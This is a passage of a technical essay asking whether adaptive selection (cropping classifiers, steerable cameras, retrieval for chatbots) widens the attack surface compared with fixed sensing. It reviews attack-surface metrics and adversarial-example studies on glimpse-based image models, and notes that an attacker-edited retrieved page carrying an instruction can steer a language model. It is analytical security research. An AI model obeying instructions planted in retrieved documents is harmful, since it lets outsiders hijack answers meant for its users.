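# Does adaptive selection widen the attack surface compared with fixed sensing?

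## Fixed sensing, adaptive selection and what an attack surface is

In adaptive selection, a system uses what it has already observed to choose what to examine next. For example, a robot turns its camera toward an object it could not identify. An image classifier finds the informative part of a photograph and enlarges it. A chatbot searches a company's files and reads the five documents closest to the question. In fixed sensing, the system examines everything, or the same things every time, whatever the input contains.

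Engineers build adaptive systems because examining everything takes a lot of resources and because a well-chosen measurement often gives a better answer. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Should Sense Better, Not Just Scale Bigger* that fitting a camera's settings to the scene raised image-classification accuracy by up to 47.58 percentage points without changing the model. Their tests varied the sensor in controlled ways and did not include attempts to fool the system.

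An attack surface is, roughly, the set of ways an attacker can get at a system. Adaptive selection could narrow it, because a system that examines less gives an attacker fewer things to tamper with. But it could also widen it, because the system chooses what to examine based on content, some of which the attacker may have written.

### One input, three systems

Nearly every adaptive system has the same four parts. The candidate pool is everything the system could examine: regions of an image, viewpoints, documents, tools or sensors. The selector scores the pool and picks what to examine closely. The reader processes what the selector picked. The output is the answer or action the reader produces.

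A steerable camera can run the same loop that *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing* (Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel, 2016) describes for the human eye. In the paper's example, a viewer has to judge the time of day in Rembrandt's *The Night Watch*. The eye resolves fine detail only near the point it fixates, so the candidate pool is every place the gaze could land. The gaze first falls on a bright area, and the paper's "observer" (the reader, in the vocabulary above) leans toward morning. The "planner" (the selector) then calculates how useful a look at every other location would be and sends the gaze to a spot it rates highly, such as the sky. The new evidence moves the estimate to night.

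"Worth" has an exact meaning in this account. Let H be entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The value of looking at location *a* is

gain(*a*) = H(now) − expected H(after looking at *a*),

and the planner picks the location with the largest gain. Suppose a camera at a door cannot tell whether a visitor holds a box or a bag and rates the two equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. A viewpoint that would settle the matter gains the full bit. A viewpoint that points to the right answer three times in four gains about 0.19 bits. The camera moves to the viewpoint that settles it. Note where the expectation comes from, though: the planner computes it from the current belief, and the current belief comes from what the sensor has already recorded. What the camera saw at the start therefore affects the final answer along two routes, as evidence in its own right and as the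 thing that steered the next look.

A cropping classifier does something similar within a single picture. Suppose the input is a large photograph of a lake with a heron near one edge. The program shrinks the photograph to a thumbnail, and a small network scores each region for how promising it looks. The program then crops the best region from the full-resolution original and passes it to a larger network, which labels it "heron". The regions are the candidate pool, the small network is the selector and the large network is the reader. The reader receives only the crop. Some designs, known as glimpse-based classifiers, take several such crops in turn.

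The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation as a way to connect a language model to corporate databases and documents. For example, an employee at a company with ten thousand documents asks how long a customer has to return an opened item. In a common design, a program has already converted each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the question's, and passes the top five to the language model with the question. The model answers "fourteen days". If one of the five documents is an outdated policy, the answer may follow it.

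The three systems differ in how much information the selector has about what it passes over. The retrieval program has processed the text of all ten thousand documents. The cropping network has processed a blurred version of the whole photograph. For a viewpoint it has not visited, the camera has only what it can predict from the views it has. An attacker can act on a selector too, so when somebody describes part of an input as "unexamined", it matters whether the selector examined it.

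### What counts as fixed

Sensing is fixed when the probability that the system examines any given set of items, *S*, is the same whatever the content of everything in the pool, *x*. Changing the content therefore doesn't change any item's chance of being examined. Three quite different arrangements satisfy this definition.

- Full coverage: *S* is the whole pool. A classifier that processes an entire image at full resolution works this way, as does a language model that receives every page of a short handbook.
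- A preset subset: *S* is the same part of the pool every time, for instance four particular cameras out of twelve. Yang and colleagues mention a ship hunting a submerged submarine along a logarithmic spiral. The crew can draw the whole route before leaving port.
- A content-blind random subset: a random draw picks *S*, and nothing in the input affects the draw. The same review gives the Lévy flight, a random search path that reproduces certain summary statistics of human eye movements.

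The spiral and the Lévy flight are both what Yang and colleagues call "preplanned" sensing, but that category is broader than fixed sensing. It includes gaze that follows visual salience, the pull of a conspicuous feature on the eye regardless of the task. Salience depends on content, so a salience-driven gaze is adaptive under the definition above. This stricter distinction is more useful for security because someone can redirect a salience-driven gaze, but not a spiral, by painting a bright spot on a wall.

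Some programs are hard to classify as fixed or adaptive. A program might pick "random" crops using a number it computes from the image file. The crops look random to an observer, but they depend on content, and anyone who can edit the file and knows the rule can change them. A retrieval program might pick documents using the question and folder labels that an administrator assigned, without scoring the documents' text. That program is adaptive, since different questions bring up different documents, but for an attacker who can write document text and cannot change the labels or the question, its selection behaves like a preset subset. The relevant test for a given attacker is whether the selection depends on the part of the content that attacker controls.

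A comparison of adaptive selection with fixed sensing needs to specify the fixed system. A selector that passes a tenth of an image to the reader passes much less than a system with full coverage, but exactly as much as a fixed system that passes a preset tenth.

### One decision or several, dropping or down-weighting

A single-step selector decides once, as do the cropping classifier that takes one crop and the retrieval program that fetches five documents together. A multi-step selector decides again after each observation, using everything it has observed so far as input.

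Single-step and multi-step selection differ in how many decisions the system makes, however many looks it takes. Yang and colleagues describe "open-loop" sensing, in which a first observation sets a whole sequence of later ones without further updates. In their example of face recognition, the viewer ranks the regions worth visiting after the first look, and the following eye movements follow that ranking. This is single-step selection because it involves only one decision, despite the many looks. In their "closed-loop" sensing, the system replans after every look, so selection is multi-step. Baek and colleagues draw a similar line among artificial systems, and they criticize existing methods for adjusting sensors because these mostly target single-shot tasks and neglect continuous interaction.

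Ideally, a multi-step planner would weigh entire sequences of future looks. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so planners usually take the single next look with the highest expected gain, a rule called greedy or myopic. The loop makes the order of observations matter, because a misleading early observation changes which ones come later. A later observation can also correct an early mistake, as it did with the painting.

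The other distinction concerns what happens to the items that lose. Under hard selection the system drops them and the reader receives nothing from them. Under soft attention the reader receives every item, each multiplied by a weight, so that its input is a weighted sum

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where the *v*'s represent the items and the weights are positive and add up to one. An item with weight 0.001 has little effect on this sum, but it has some, and a large enough value of *v* could make up for the small weight. An item that lost a hard selection has no such route to the reader. It can still affect the outcome through the selector, by scoring high enough to displace something else or by altering how the selector scores its neighbours.

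Many real systems both drop inputs and weight what remains. For example, a retrieval program drops all but five documents, and the language model then applies soft attention across the words of those five. Dropping is most final at the sensor. Baek and colleagues point out that a sensor's settings shape the measurement before it becomes digital data, so any information those settings lose cannot be recovered. A classifier that crops an image badly can go back to the original file, but that file won't include anything the camera was pointed away from.

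### The attack surface in software security

*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that used the phrase "attack surface" and found that 459 of them (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. It found 48 different definitions among the rest, and sorted the ones that other works had cited into six themes. Some definitions cover the paths data can take through a system, others cover only the flaws an attacker can reach, and a few describe the defences. If only flaws count, a program without flaws has no attack surface. People who disagree about whether adaptive selection "widens the attack surface" may therefore be disagreeing about what the phrase means.

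The line of work that Theisen and colleagues treat as canonical began in 2003, when Michael Howard at Microsoft listed features of Windows that attackers tended to exploit. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) extended the list to twenty features and gave each a weight. An open network socket counts 1.0. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server switched on scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after an administrator had worked through Microsoft's security checklist. Machines locked down this way also escaped the Code Red worm, which gives the weights some support, though the researchers more or less acknowledged that they had set them by expert judgment.

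Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list of known trouble spots with a general definition. An attacker has to send data into a system or get data out of it, so they define the attack surface as the set of the system's resources that an attacker can use to do either. They sort these resources into three kinds. Methods are the procedures in the code that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, that an attacker uses to invoke those methods. Data items are persistent things, such as files, that an attacker can write and the system will read later.

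Each resource then gets a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. Damage potential reflects what the attacker gains, so a method running with full administrator privilege weighs more than one running without it. Effort reflects the access rights the attacker must acquire beforehand. Adding up the ratios within each kind gives three totals, one each for methods, channels and data:

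⟨Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items⟩.

Howard and colleagues adopt an older definition of a vulnerability as an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation. If the attack surface is the doors and windows of a house, a vulnerability is a broken lock. Manadhata and Wing state explicitly that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, and that a small one does not imply few.

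Risk is different again because it includes probability. It is usually calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad event by its consequence and adding the products. Manadhata and Wing show that their attack surface measure has the same form with every probability set to one. They assume that every method, channel and data item has an exploitable flaw because, they argue, nobody can predict which ones do. They also leave out the attacker's skill and resources to make the measure depend only on the design. Most machine learning experiments instead measure how often a specified attacker succeeds.

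Counting inputs, even with weights, can give a silly answer, as an example from Manadhata and Wing shows. System A has 1,000 entry points, each with a damage-to-effort ratio of 1, and System B has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. A therefore has the larger attack surface, 1,000 to 999, although most people would rather defend A. Manadhata and Wing reply that they compare only similar systems, where such extremes should not come up. That reply works for two versions of a file server, but it is much weaker here, because a reader that weighs a thousand passages lightly and a reader that relies on the one passage a selector gave it look a lot like A and B.

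### Carrying the idea over to systems that select

Attackers can target other parts of a machine-learning system besides its model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the system as a pipeline in which sensors or data stores supply the input, software processes it, a model produces an output, and something acts on that output, for instance by stopping a car at a sign. An attacker can interfere at each stage, and also earlier, during the collection of training data. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) likewise says vulnerabilities can arise in the sensors, the data processing and the runtime monitoring tools. For chatbots, a diagram in a NIST slide deck includes documents, databases and the web among the parts of the architecture open to attack. A selector sits between the data and the model in this pipeline.

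The formal definition of an attack surface partly settles whether adding a selector enlarges it. Manadhata and Wing call one system's surface larger than another's when it contains all the same resources and at least one more, and they prove that the larger surface admits more potential attacks, other things being equal. By this definition, putting a selector in front of a reader that covers a whole pool of documents enlarges the surface. The selector adds new methods, and the documents all stay on the surface because the selector reads each one to score it.

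Other things may not be equal, however. Once weights are included, the ranking also requires each shared resource to be at least as useful to the attacker in the larger system as in the smaller one. A selector may break that condition, because a document that would have reached the reader automatically must now compete to be selected, which may require effort from the attacker. (This stretches the definition's notion of effort, which covers access rights but not competition.) If the condition fails, the definition does not rank the two systems.

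Howard and colleagues warned about a related problem with single totals. A system with *N* weaknesses of one type and none of another gets the same total as a system with the reverse, so the total doesn't show which type each system has. The researchers advised comparing systems one type of weakness at a time. For adaptive selection, it helps to split "wider" into three measures.

- Reach is how much of the attacker-controllable input can influence the output by any path, the selector included.
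- Leverage is how much the output changes for each item the attacker controls.
- Entry points are the components or channels through which an attacker can act, such as the reader, the selector or the selector's training data.

Manadhata and Wing use "entry point" more narrowly, for methods that receive data, and they distinguish direct entry points from indirect ones. A web server's login function is a direct entry point because it receives data straight from a user, while the authentication module behind it is indirect because it receives that data through the login function. A reader placed behind a selector likewise becomes an indirect entry point, at least for documents.

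A single design change can move the three measures in different directions. Suppose a language model answers questions from a fifty-page handbook and an attacker can edit one page. With full coverage, the model receives the edited page along with the other forty-nine, which also influence the answer. Now suppose a selector passes the model only the page that best matches the question. Leverage may go up, because whenever the edited page is selected, it is the only page the model receives. The number of entry points goes up by one for the selector, and by another if outsiders can contribute to the data that trained it. Reach depends on what the selector scores. If it scores the full text, every page can still affect the outcome and reach does not change. If it scores only chapter titles that the attacker cannot edit, the text of unselected pages cannot affect the output, and reach falls to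 a single page for any one question.

If the model always reads a preset subset, such as the same five pages, reach shrinks to those pages and there is no selector to attack. Leverage may rise, however, because fewer pages influence the decision.

With either fixed or adaptive sensing, an attacker's leverage also depends on how the reader uses the evidence. If the reader averages its evidence, each item has little influence under full coverage. If the reader is a language model that follows an instruction wherever it finds one, a single page has very high leverage even when the model reads all fifty, and a selector can add little to it. Any argument that full coverage dilutes an attacker's influence therefore assumes that the reader limits the influence of each item.

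Adaptive selection can add points where data leaves a system as well as points where an attacker can get in. NIST's glossary counts both as part of the *attack surface*, which includes the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect on it, or extract data from it. A chatbot that sends search queries to an outside service passes information out with each query, unlike one that always reads the same local files.

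### Describing an attack

Many of the terms used in experiments on these systems describe what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers study such attacks to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

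These labels need some care when a system has a selector, because an attacker may know one component and not the other. Some experimenters would report an attack as white-box if the attacker had the reader's complete internals, perhaps because the developers built the reader on a public model, but knew nothing about the selector.

A defence-aware attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. The literature calls it an "adaptive attack", a term unrelated to adaptive sensing. NIST treats it as part of white-box analysis, in which the attacker's knowledge of the mitigations is tracked explicitly. A good test result is weaker evidence of security if the attack was not defence-aware. For example, if somebody adds a cropping step to a classifier and then tests it with images built to fool the uncropped version, the test shows how the new system copes with an attacker who doesn't know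 about the cropping, and an attacker who does know may do better.

The effect of selection also depends on how the attacker alters the input. An adversarial example is an input that stays close to an ordinary one but makes the model give the output the attacker wants. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and in images it usually consists of slight changes to many pixels, often too faint for a person to see. An adversarial patch concentrates the change in one area, such as a printed sticker, where the attacker may use any colours. A perturbation spread across the whole image is present in every crop, but a hard selector may include all, part or none of a patch.

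The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves a stated goal, so it depends on which goal is stated. For example, an attacker might plant a lure, meaning content made to be selected. Suppose the selector picks it in 80 of 100 trials, and the reader gives the attacker's preferred answer in 40 of those 80. A researcher could correctly report a success rate of 80% for attacking the selector, 50% for attacking the reader once it has the lure, or 40% for attacking the whole system. Only the 40% figure can be compared with the success rate against a system that has no selector.

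Even end-to-end figures are comparable only when both systems face the same attacker. Howard and colleagues allowed comparisons only between systems with the same threat model, and they called it a big mistake to score Windows against Linux. Similarly, if an attacker has full knowledge of a full-coverage classifier but has to guess at the selector in an adaptive one, a lower success rate against the adaptive system may come from the guessing.

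## The argument that examining less exposes less

Suppose someone sticks an adversarial patch in the corner of a photograph of a dog. A classifier with full coverage processes the patch along with the dog. A classifier that finds the dog's head, crops it and labels the crop has much less to do with the patch, so the attack ought to fail more often. This is the main argument for thinking that adaptive selection is safer than full coverage, and it has three premises:

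- The attacker controls only part of the input.
- Input that the selector rejects cannot affect the output.
- The attacker cannot determine what the selector picks.

With the patch, the attacker controls only part of the image, but most laboratory attacks on image classifiers perturb the whole image and so reach every crop. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, make the weaker claim that the perturbation is uneven across the image, so a system that looks from several positions will probably get some looks that it hardly affects.

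The other two premises depend on each other. Suppose a hard selector passes the regions S(*x*) of an image *x* to the reader. Now somebody alters only the rejected regions, which turns *x* into *x*′. The output is certain to stay the same if

S(*x*′) = S(*x*).

A preset crop always meets this condition. An adaptive selector meets it only when the alteration leaves the selection unchanged. An attacker who can shift the selection by editing rejected regions can therefore change the output without touching anything the reader would otherwise have received. (A preset crop has a different weakness. Nobody can move it, but anyone who knows where it is can put the patch inside it.)

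### Rejected regions still pass through the selector

The Glance and Focus Network (GFNet), one of two systems that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, first shrinks a 224-by-224-pixel photograph to a 96-by-96 thumbnail. One network makes a provisional prediction from the thumbnail, and another uses the same features to propose a point to examine next. GFNet then crops a 96-by-96 patch at full resolution around that point, updates its prediction and proposes another point. After three crops, it gives a final answer that combines information from the thumbnail and all three crops.

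Each crop covers about 18% of the photograph, so the three together cover at most 55%, but the thumbnail covers all of it. A perturbed pixel outside every crop can still affect both the prediction and the choice of crops through the thumbnail. Any part of the image can therefore influence GFNet's output, just as it can with a full-coverage classifier. GFNet does take in most of the image at reduced resolution, which may weaken a perturbation but doesn't exclude it.

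Other designs keep rejected regions away from the reader more strictly. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) describes a classifier that chooses among 361 overlapping windows of 77 by 77 pixels and averages the predictions from those it picks. It correctly labelled 75% of test photographs on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, using windows that covered less than a third of each photograph. Pixels outside those windows do not contribute directly to the label.

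Parts of the image that the system rejects can still influence which windows it picks. Saccader computes features for all 361 locations before it selects any, and its attention network combines information across a wide area of the image. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the classifier remains just as interpretable, since the evidence for a label still comes from identifiable windows. That is reasonable for tracing the evidence, but a security analyst also has to consider what led the system to select those windows, which may include parts of the image that it rejected.

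Some newer designs concentrate this influence in a single map of salient locations. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) explores whether one such map, computed in one pass, can drive every later glimpse. This avoids recomputing the map at each step, but a perturbation that distorts it could misdirect the whole sequence, with no later map to correct the error. The premise that rejected input has no effect is strictly true only when the selector never processes that input, as when a camera has not yet pointed at it.

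### Tests with perturbations built on other networks

Even if rejected input has some effect, selection could make attacks harder in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues compared GFNet and a second system, FALcon, with ResNet50, a widely used classifier that processes the full image at once. GFNet and FALcon also use ResNet50 networks to classify what they select, so the classifiers in all three systems have the same basic architecture.

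FALcon begins from a preset grid of points, twenty in the paper's illustration. At each point, a localizer network examines a small window. If the window contains no sign of an object, the localizer moves on to another point. Otherwise it expands the window step by step until the window seems to enclose the object. FALcon then passes the window with the highest confidence, reduced in size, to its classifier. The starting points do not depend on the photograph, so this part of FALcon is fixed sensing, while the expansion and the final choice of window are adaptive.

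The researchers used transfer attacks, in which an attacker builds a perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and tries it on another. They attacked all 50,000 of their ImageNet test images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the best known of the four attacks they used, repeatedly adjusts the image within that limit in the direction that increases the surrogate's error. The other three are related methods. The table gives the percentage of images each system labelled correctly. Its last column is for a ResNet50 with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

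| Surrogate | Attack | ResNet50 | FALcon | GFNet | ResNet50 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 76.15 | 72.97 | 75.88 | 47.91 |
| ResNet34 | PGD | 31.46 | 49.83 | 57.82 | 47.63 |
| ResNet34 | MIFGSM | 20.20 | 37.01 | 48.60 | 47.37 |
| ResNet34 | VMIFGSM | 11.61 | 29.40 | 41.17 | 47.16 |
| ResNet34 | P-IFGSM | 31.62 | 40.46 | 46.93 | 46.94 |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 0.00 | 31.73 | 51.85 | 47.68 |
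| ResNet50 | MIFGSM | 0.00 | 19.96 | 42.16 | 47.36 |
| ResNet50 | VMIFGSM | 0.00 | 12.07 | 32.33 | 47.22 |
| ResNet50 | P-IFGSM | 0.00 | 27.37 | 43.33 | 46.83 |

When the surrogate was ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, GFNet correctly labelled 1.5 to 3.5 times as many attacked images as ResNet50 did, depending on the attack, and FALcon labelled 1.3 to 2.5 times as many. The pattern was similar when the surrogate was DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. Under PGD, ResNet50 scored 30.91%, FALcon 43.19% and GFNet 55.59%.

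In the rows with ResNet50 as the surrogate, the attacker built the perturbation on the baseline itself, so the attack is white-box against the baseline and a transfer attack against the other two. The zeros in those rows are therefore weak evidence about whether selection helps. FALcon's scores are more informative because its classifier is a ResNet50 not fine-tuned for smaller crops, so the attacker probably knew the classifier well but not the selector. Cropping and resizing disrupted the perturbation enough for FALcon to classify 31.73% of the PGD images correctly.

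The active systems had a smaller advantage against perturbations built on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and process them with attention. Mukherjee and colleagues tested three such surrogates on 1,000 images. GFNet scored 35.0%, 22.5% and 15.8%, and ResNet50 scored 32.0%, 13.3% and 10.3%. FALcon did worse than ResNet50 against the first surrogate, at 21.0%, although it also started from a lower accuracy on unattacked images. Focal Net, a full-coverage network without adversarial training, slightly beat GFNet in the same test, at 35.6%.

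Two features of the set-up favour the active systems. GFNet normally stops as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, but Mukherjee and colleagues switched this off so that it always took all four looks. In ordinary use, a perturbation that produced a wrong answer with high confidence at the first glance would stop GFNet before any crop could correct the mistake. More importantly, they ran no white-box attack on GFNet or FALcon. They say they wanted to measure the robustness that comes with the design, against an attacker who doesn't know the system's details. That is legitimate, but it assumes that the attacker cannot determine what the selector picks.

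### How much of the gain comes from shrinking the image

Unlike ResNet50, GFNet selects which regions to process, makes more than one pass, and works with small images. The small images could matter a great deal even without selection, because shrinking an image distorts a perturbation that the attacker computed at full size.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by shrinking the attacked images to 96 and 128 pixels square and giving them to the ordinary ResNet50. They compared its accuracy with that of GFNet versions trained at each size. The results are again percentages of correct labels.

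| Surrogate and attack | ResNet50, full size | ResNet50, shrunk to 96 | GFNet at 96 | ResNet50, shrunk to 128 | GFNet at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.15 | 52.42 | 75.88 | 64.42 | 76.70 |
| ResNet34, PGD | 31.46 | 46.03 | 57.82 | 54.10 | 55.46 |
| ResNet34, MIFGSM | 20.20 | 41.05 | 48.60 | 45.73 | 44.72 |
| ResNet50, PGD | 0.00 | 46.00 | 51.85 | 51.41 | 45.98 |
| ResNet50, MIFGSM | 0.00 | 41.07 | 42.16 | 42.31 | 34.76 |

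Take PGD with ResNet34 as the surrogate. GFNet leads the full-size ResNet50 by 57.82 − 31.46 = 26.36 percentage points. Shrinking alone raises ResNet50 by 46.03 − 31.46 = 14.57 points. Its share of the gap is

14.57 / 26.36 ≈ 55%.

The same calculation gives 73% for MIFGSM. At 128 pixels, shrinking accounts for 94% of the gap under PGD, and the shrunken ResNet50 beats GFNet under the other three combinations of surrogate and attack.

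Even the 55% may be too low. The ordinary ResNet50 was trained on larger images and does poorly on small ones, scoring only 52.42% at 96 pixels without an attack. The attack lowers its accuracy by about 6 points and GFNet's by 18. A ResNet50 trained on small images would start from a higher accuracy and might keep much of that lead under attack. This is not certain, because the photographs that the ordinary ResNet50 still classifies correctly at 96 pixels are probably the easy ones, which may also be harder to attack. The researchers did not include a ResNet50 trained at 96 pixels, which would have helped settle this.

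Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a test that removes the benefit of shrinking. They shrank the images before building the perturbation, so that shrinking didn't distort it. With ResNet34 as the surrogate, GFNet's accuracy under PGD at 96 pixels fell from 57.82% to 34.40%, and ResNet50's fell from 46.03% to 13.24%. Shrinking therefore can't explain GFNet's remaining lead of 21 points, which they attribute to learning at low resolution. A classifier with full coverage could also learn that way.

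Isolating the effect of choosing where to look would require replacing GFNet's proposed crops with the same number of crops at preset positions and changing nothing else. Without that comparison, the results suggest that small images, and perhaps repeated looks, protect against transferred perturbations, but they don't show that choosing where to look adds any protection.

Mukherjee and colleagues use FALcon to argue for multiple looks. They plotted which of its starting points led to a correct label before and after an attack. Fewer points worked afterwards, but several usually still did. When they counted FALcon as correct if any of its candidate windows gave the right label, its accuracy under PGD from ResNet34 rose from 49.83% to 53.76%. This scoring requires the correct label, which a real system wouldn't have. The useful variety in FALcon's looks also begins with the grid, which doesn't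 depend on the photograph's content.

The same plots contain evidence against the argument. In one attacked photograph, the localizer found an "object" far from the real one, at a point it had passed over in the original. The attacker had built the perturbation on an ordinary classifier without knowing anything about the localizer, yet it changed what FALcon selected. An attacker who did know about the localizer could presumably do this on purpose.

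### White-box attacks on models with attention

An older DeepMind experiment did give the attacker full knowledge of a model that looks at an image repeatedly. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) describes the model, S3TA, which uses soft attention. A large ResNet-152 network processes the whole image once and produces a 28-by-28 grid of features. A smaller recurrent network then queries the grid repeatedly. Each query produces weights over the grid's locations, and the weighted sum of the features helps determine the next query.

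Zoran and colleagues adversarially trained both S3TA and an ordinary ResNet-152. They then attacked each model with PGD, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label and allowing each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. After 1,000 attack steps, ResNet-152 labelled 29.5% of the images correctly. S3TA labelled 34.0% correctly with two attention steps, 38.0% with four, 38.5% with eight and 38.7% with sixteen. The researchers describe a "computational race" in which the defender can answer a stronger attack with more attention steps.

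The results support a modest version of that claim. Most of the improvement came in the first four steps, and the next twelve added less than a percentage point. The attack success rate, counting only cases in which the model gave the attacker's chosen label, was slightly higher with sixteen steps (48.2%) than with eight (47.1%). The advantage over ResNet-152 was more durable. It persisted under attacks of 10,000 steps and grew when the researchers used stronger attacks during training. With that training, a sixteen-step S3TA scored 46.1% after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 36.2% for ResNet-152.

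Other attacks reduced accuracy further. When Zoran and colleagues replaced PGD's update rule with a different optimizer, this stronger S3TA's accuracy after 250 attack steps fell from 46.7% to 36.8%, though it stayed ahead of the other models. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, a sixteen-step S3TA got 9.8% of the images right, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-152. The researchers acknowledged that PGD might not be the most suitable attack on a sequential model and that they used it for lack of a better one.

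S3TA is therefore some evidence that repeated attention can help against an informed attacker, but it is poor evidence that examining less helps, because its first network processes every pixel and its soft attention discards nothing. In fact, Zoran and colleagues suggest that the model resists attack better because its decision draws on large parts of the image, so an attacker has to make coordinated changes over a wide area where a local change might otherwise have been enough.

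Zoran and colleagues also report that attacks often worked by drawing the model's attention away from the main object. In one example, the attacker wanted the label "bloodhound". The perturbation made a group of branches in the background look faintly like a dog, and some of the model's attention moved there. The rest stayed on the main object, but the model still gave the wrong label.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, had already found similar behaviour in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph. They attacked two models that weight regions of the photograph according to the question, and had full knowledge of both models' internals. The attack succeeded in all 100 cases in a set where the models had originally answered correctly and the attacker's answer was plausible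 for the question. It succeeded in roughly 95% of 30,000 combinations of image, question and target answer.

In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, the perturbation moved the models' attention to something that suited the wrong answer. When asked about a stop sign, both attacked models attended to a nearby street sign and answered that the picture showed a one-way sign. In another picture, attention moved from rail tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus. Xu and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so the examples show that an attacker can redirect attention, but not how often an attack needs to do so.

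An attacker may not need to change which regions a system selects. Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, which proposes regions of a photograph and writes a caption for each, and they designed the attack to leave its choice of regions unchanged. For all but 17 of 5,000 pairs of photograph and target caption, at least one of DenseCap's five most confident captions roughly matched the target. In one case it correctly located the plates in a picture, but the perturbation inside those regions led it to caption each plate "a window on a building". Selection gives little protection against an attacker who can alter what the system is supposed to examine.

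The attacks' success rate fell to 7.8% for one model and 4.6% for the other when the target answer made no sense for the question, such as a colour in reply to "how many". This limit came from what the models had learned about questions and answers, not from where they looked.

None of these white-box tests compares a hard selector with fixed sensing. But they show that an attacker with enough access can often determine what a model attends to, and that the argument's third premise is an assumption about the attacker's access.

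### Fixation points that the attack could not move

A different kind of system keeps the whole image but blurs most of it. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) imitated the human eye with a filter called R-Blur. Given a fixation point, R-Blur adds some noise to the image, then blurs it and reduces its colour, with both effects growing stronger further from that point. An ordinary classifier processes the result. For each test image, a network that predicts human gaze chose five fixation points, and the system combined the classifier's scores from all five.

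Shah and Raj tested the system with white-box attacks, removing its components one at a time. On a ten-category set of photographs, the complete system kept about 45% accuracy under an attack that reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy almost to zero. Noise during training contributed most, followed by the blur and then the use of several fixation points, which did clearly better than a single central point. This last comparison is close to a test of adaptive against fixed sensing, but it changes both the number of points and how the system chooses them, so five preset points might have done just as well.

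The attack also could not influence the fixation points, because Shah and Raj computed them on the unattacked images and kept them in place throughout. They had a good reason, since moving or random fixation points can interfere with an attack's calculations and make it look weaker than it is. But the experiment therefore assumes the argument's third premise. In a deployed system, the gaze network would receive the attacked image, and the attacker could target that network too.

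Shah and Raj also obtained formal guarantees for R-Blur, using a statistical method that certifies a prediction against any change up to a given size. For these tests they preset the fixation points, using either the centre of the image or the centre and the four corners, so the guarantees don't cover the gaze network.

Shah and Raj also estimated how much a better choice of fixation point could help. For each image, they tried 49 points on a regular grid and counted the image as correct if any of them gave the right label. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on unattacked images, depending on the dataset, and by less on attacked images. These gains are a best case, because picking the point requires knowing the right answer. They suggest that good selection improves ordinary accuracy more than resistance to attack, even when the attacker leaves the selector alone.

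Full coverage with adversarial training did better than R-Blur under white-box attack. On ImageNet, averaged over several attack strengths, the ordinary classifier was 0.1% accurate, R-Blur 17.2% and the adversarially trained classifier 43.5%. R-Blur and the adversarially trained classifier had nearly the same accuracy on unattacked images, about 61%. R-Blur was more accurate on images with ordinary damage, such as fog or compression, but a designer mainly worried about a well-informed attacker would get more from adversarial training than from blurring the periphery. A designer could also combine the two, much as S3TA combined adversarial training with attention.

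There is little more recent evidence. Active vision models still have much the same components as the first deep-learning versions from 2014, according to *FoAViS* (2026), a study of how such models learn where to look. One is the policy that chooses the next fixation, so attackers still have the entry point that R-Blur's tests left out. Mukherjee and colleagues expected their results to prompt white-box attacks designed for active vision, but published attacks that jointly target the selector and reader of a glimpse-based classifier appear to be rare.

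*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of examining less, because it varies how much of an image a model examines. Its model selects image tokens around fixation points, and a budget limits how much of the image it can use. Under a PGD attack, an ordinary vision transformer of similar size labelled 1.0% of images correctly. The selective model labelled 9.4% correctly with a budget of 0.2, 3.8% with 0.3, 1.3% with 0.5, and roughly 1% with larger budgets. Accuracy under attack rose as the budget shrank, as the argument predicts. But most of the gain was gone at a budget of 0.3, and even at 0.2 the model mislabelled about nine images in ten.

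## Extra viewpoints as a check on deception

The cropping classifiers GFNet and FALcon can only re-crop pixels the attacker has already set, while a moving camera records new ones. Suppose a man wears glasses with an adversarial patch printed on the frames, and a door camera mistakes him for an employee. If the camera moves fifteen degrees to the left, the frames look narrower, the light falls on them differently and more of his cheek is visible, so the match may fail. He therefore needs a pattern that works from every position the camera might take.

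This is the second argument for adaptive selection. The first recommended examining less than the whole input, while this one recommends examining more than a single view. It makes four claims:

- A pattern that deceives the system from one viewpoint often fails from another.
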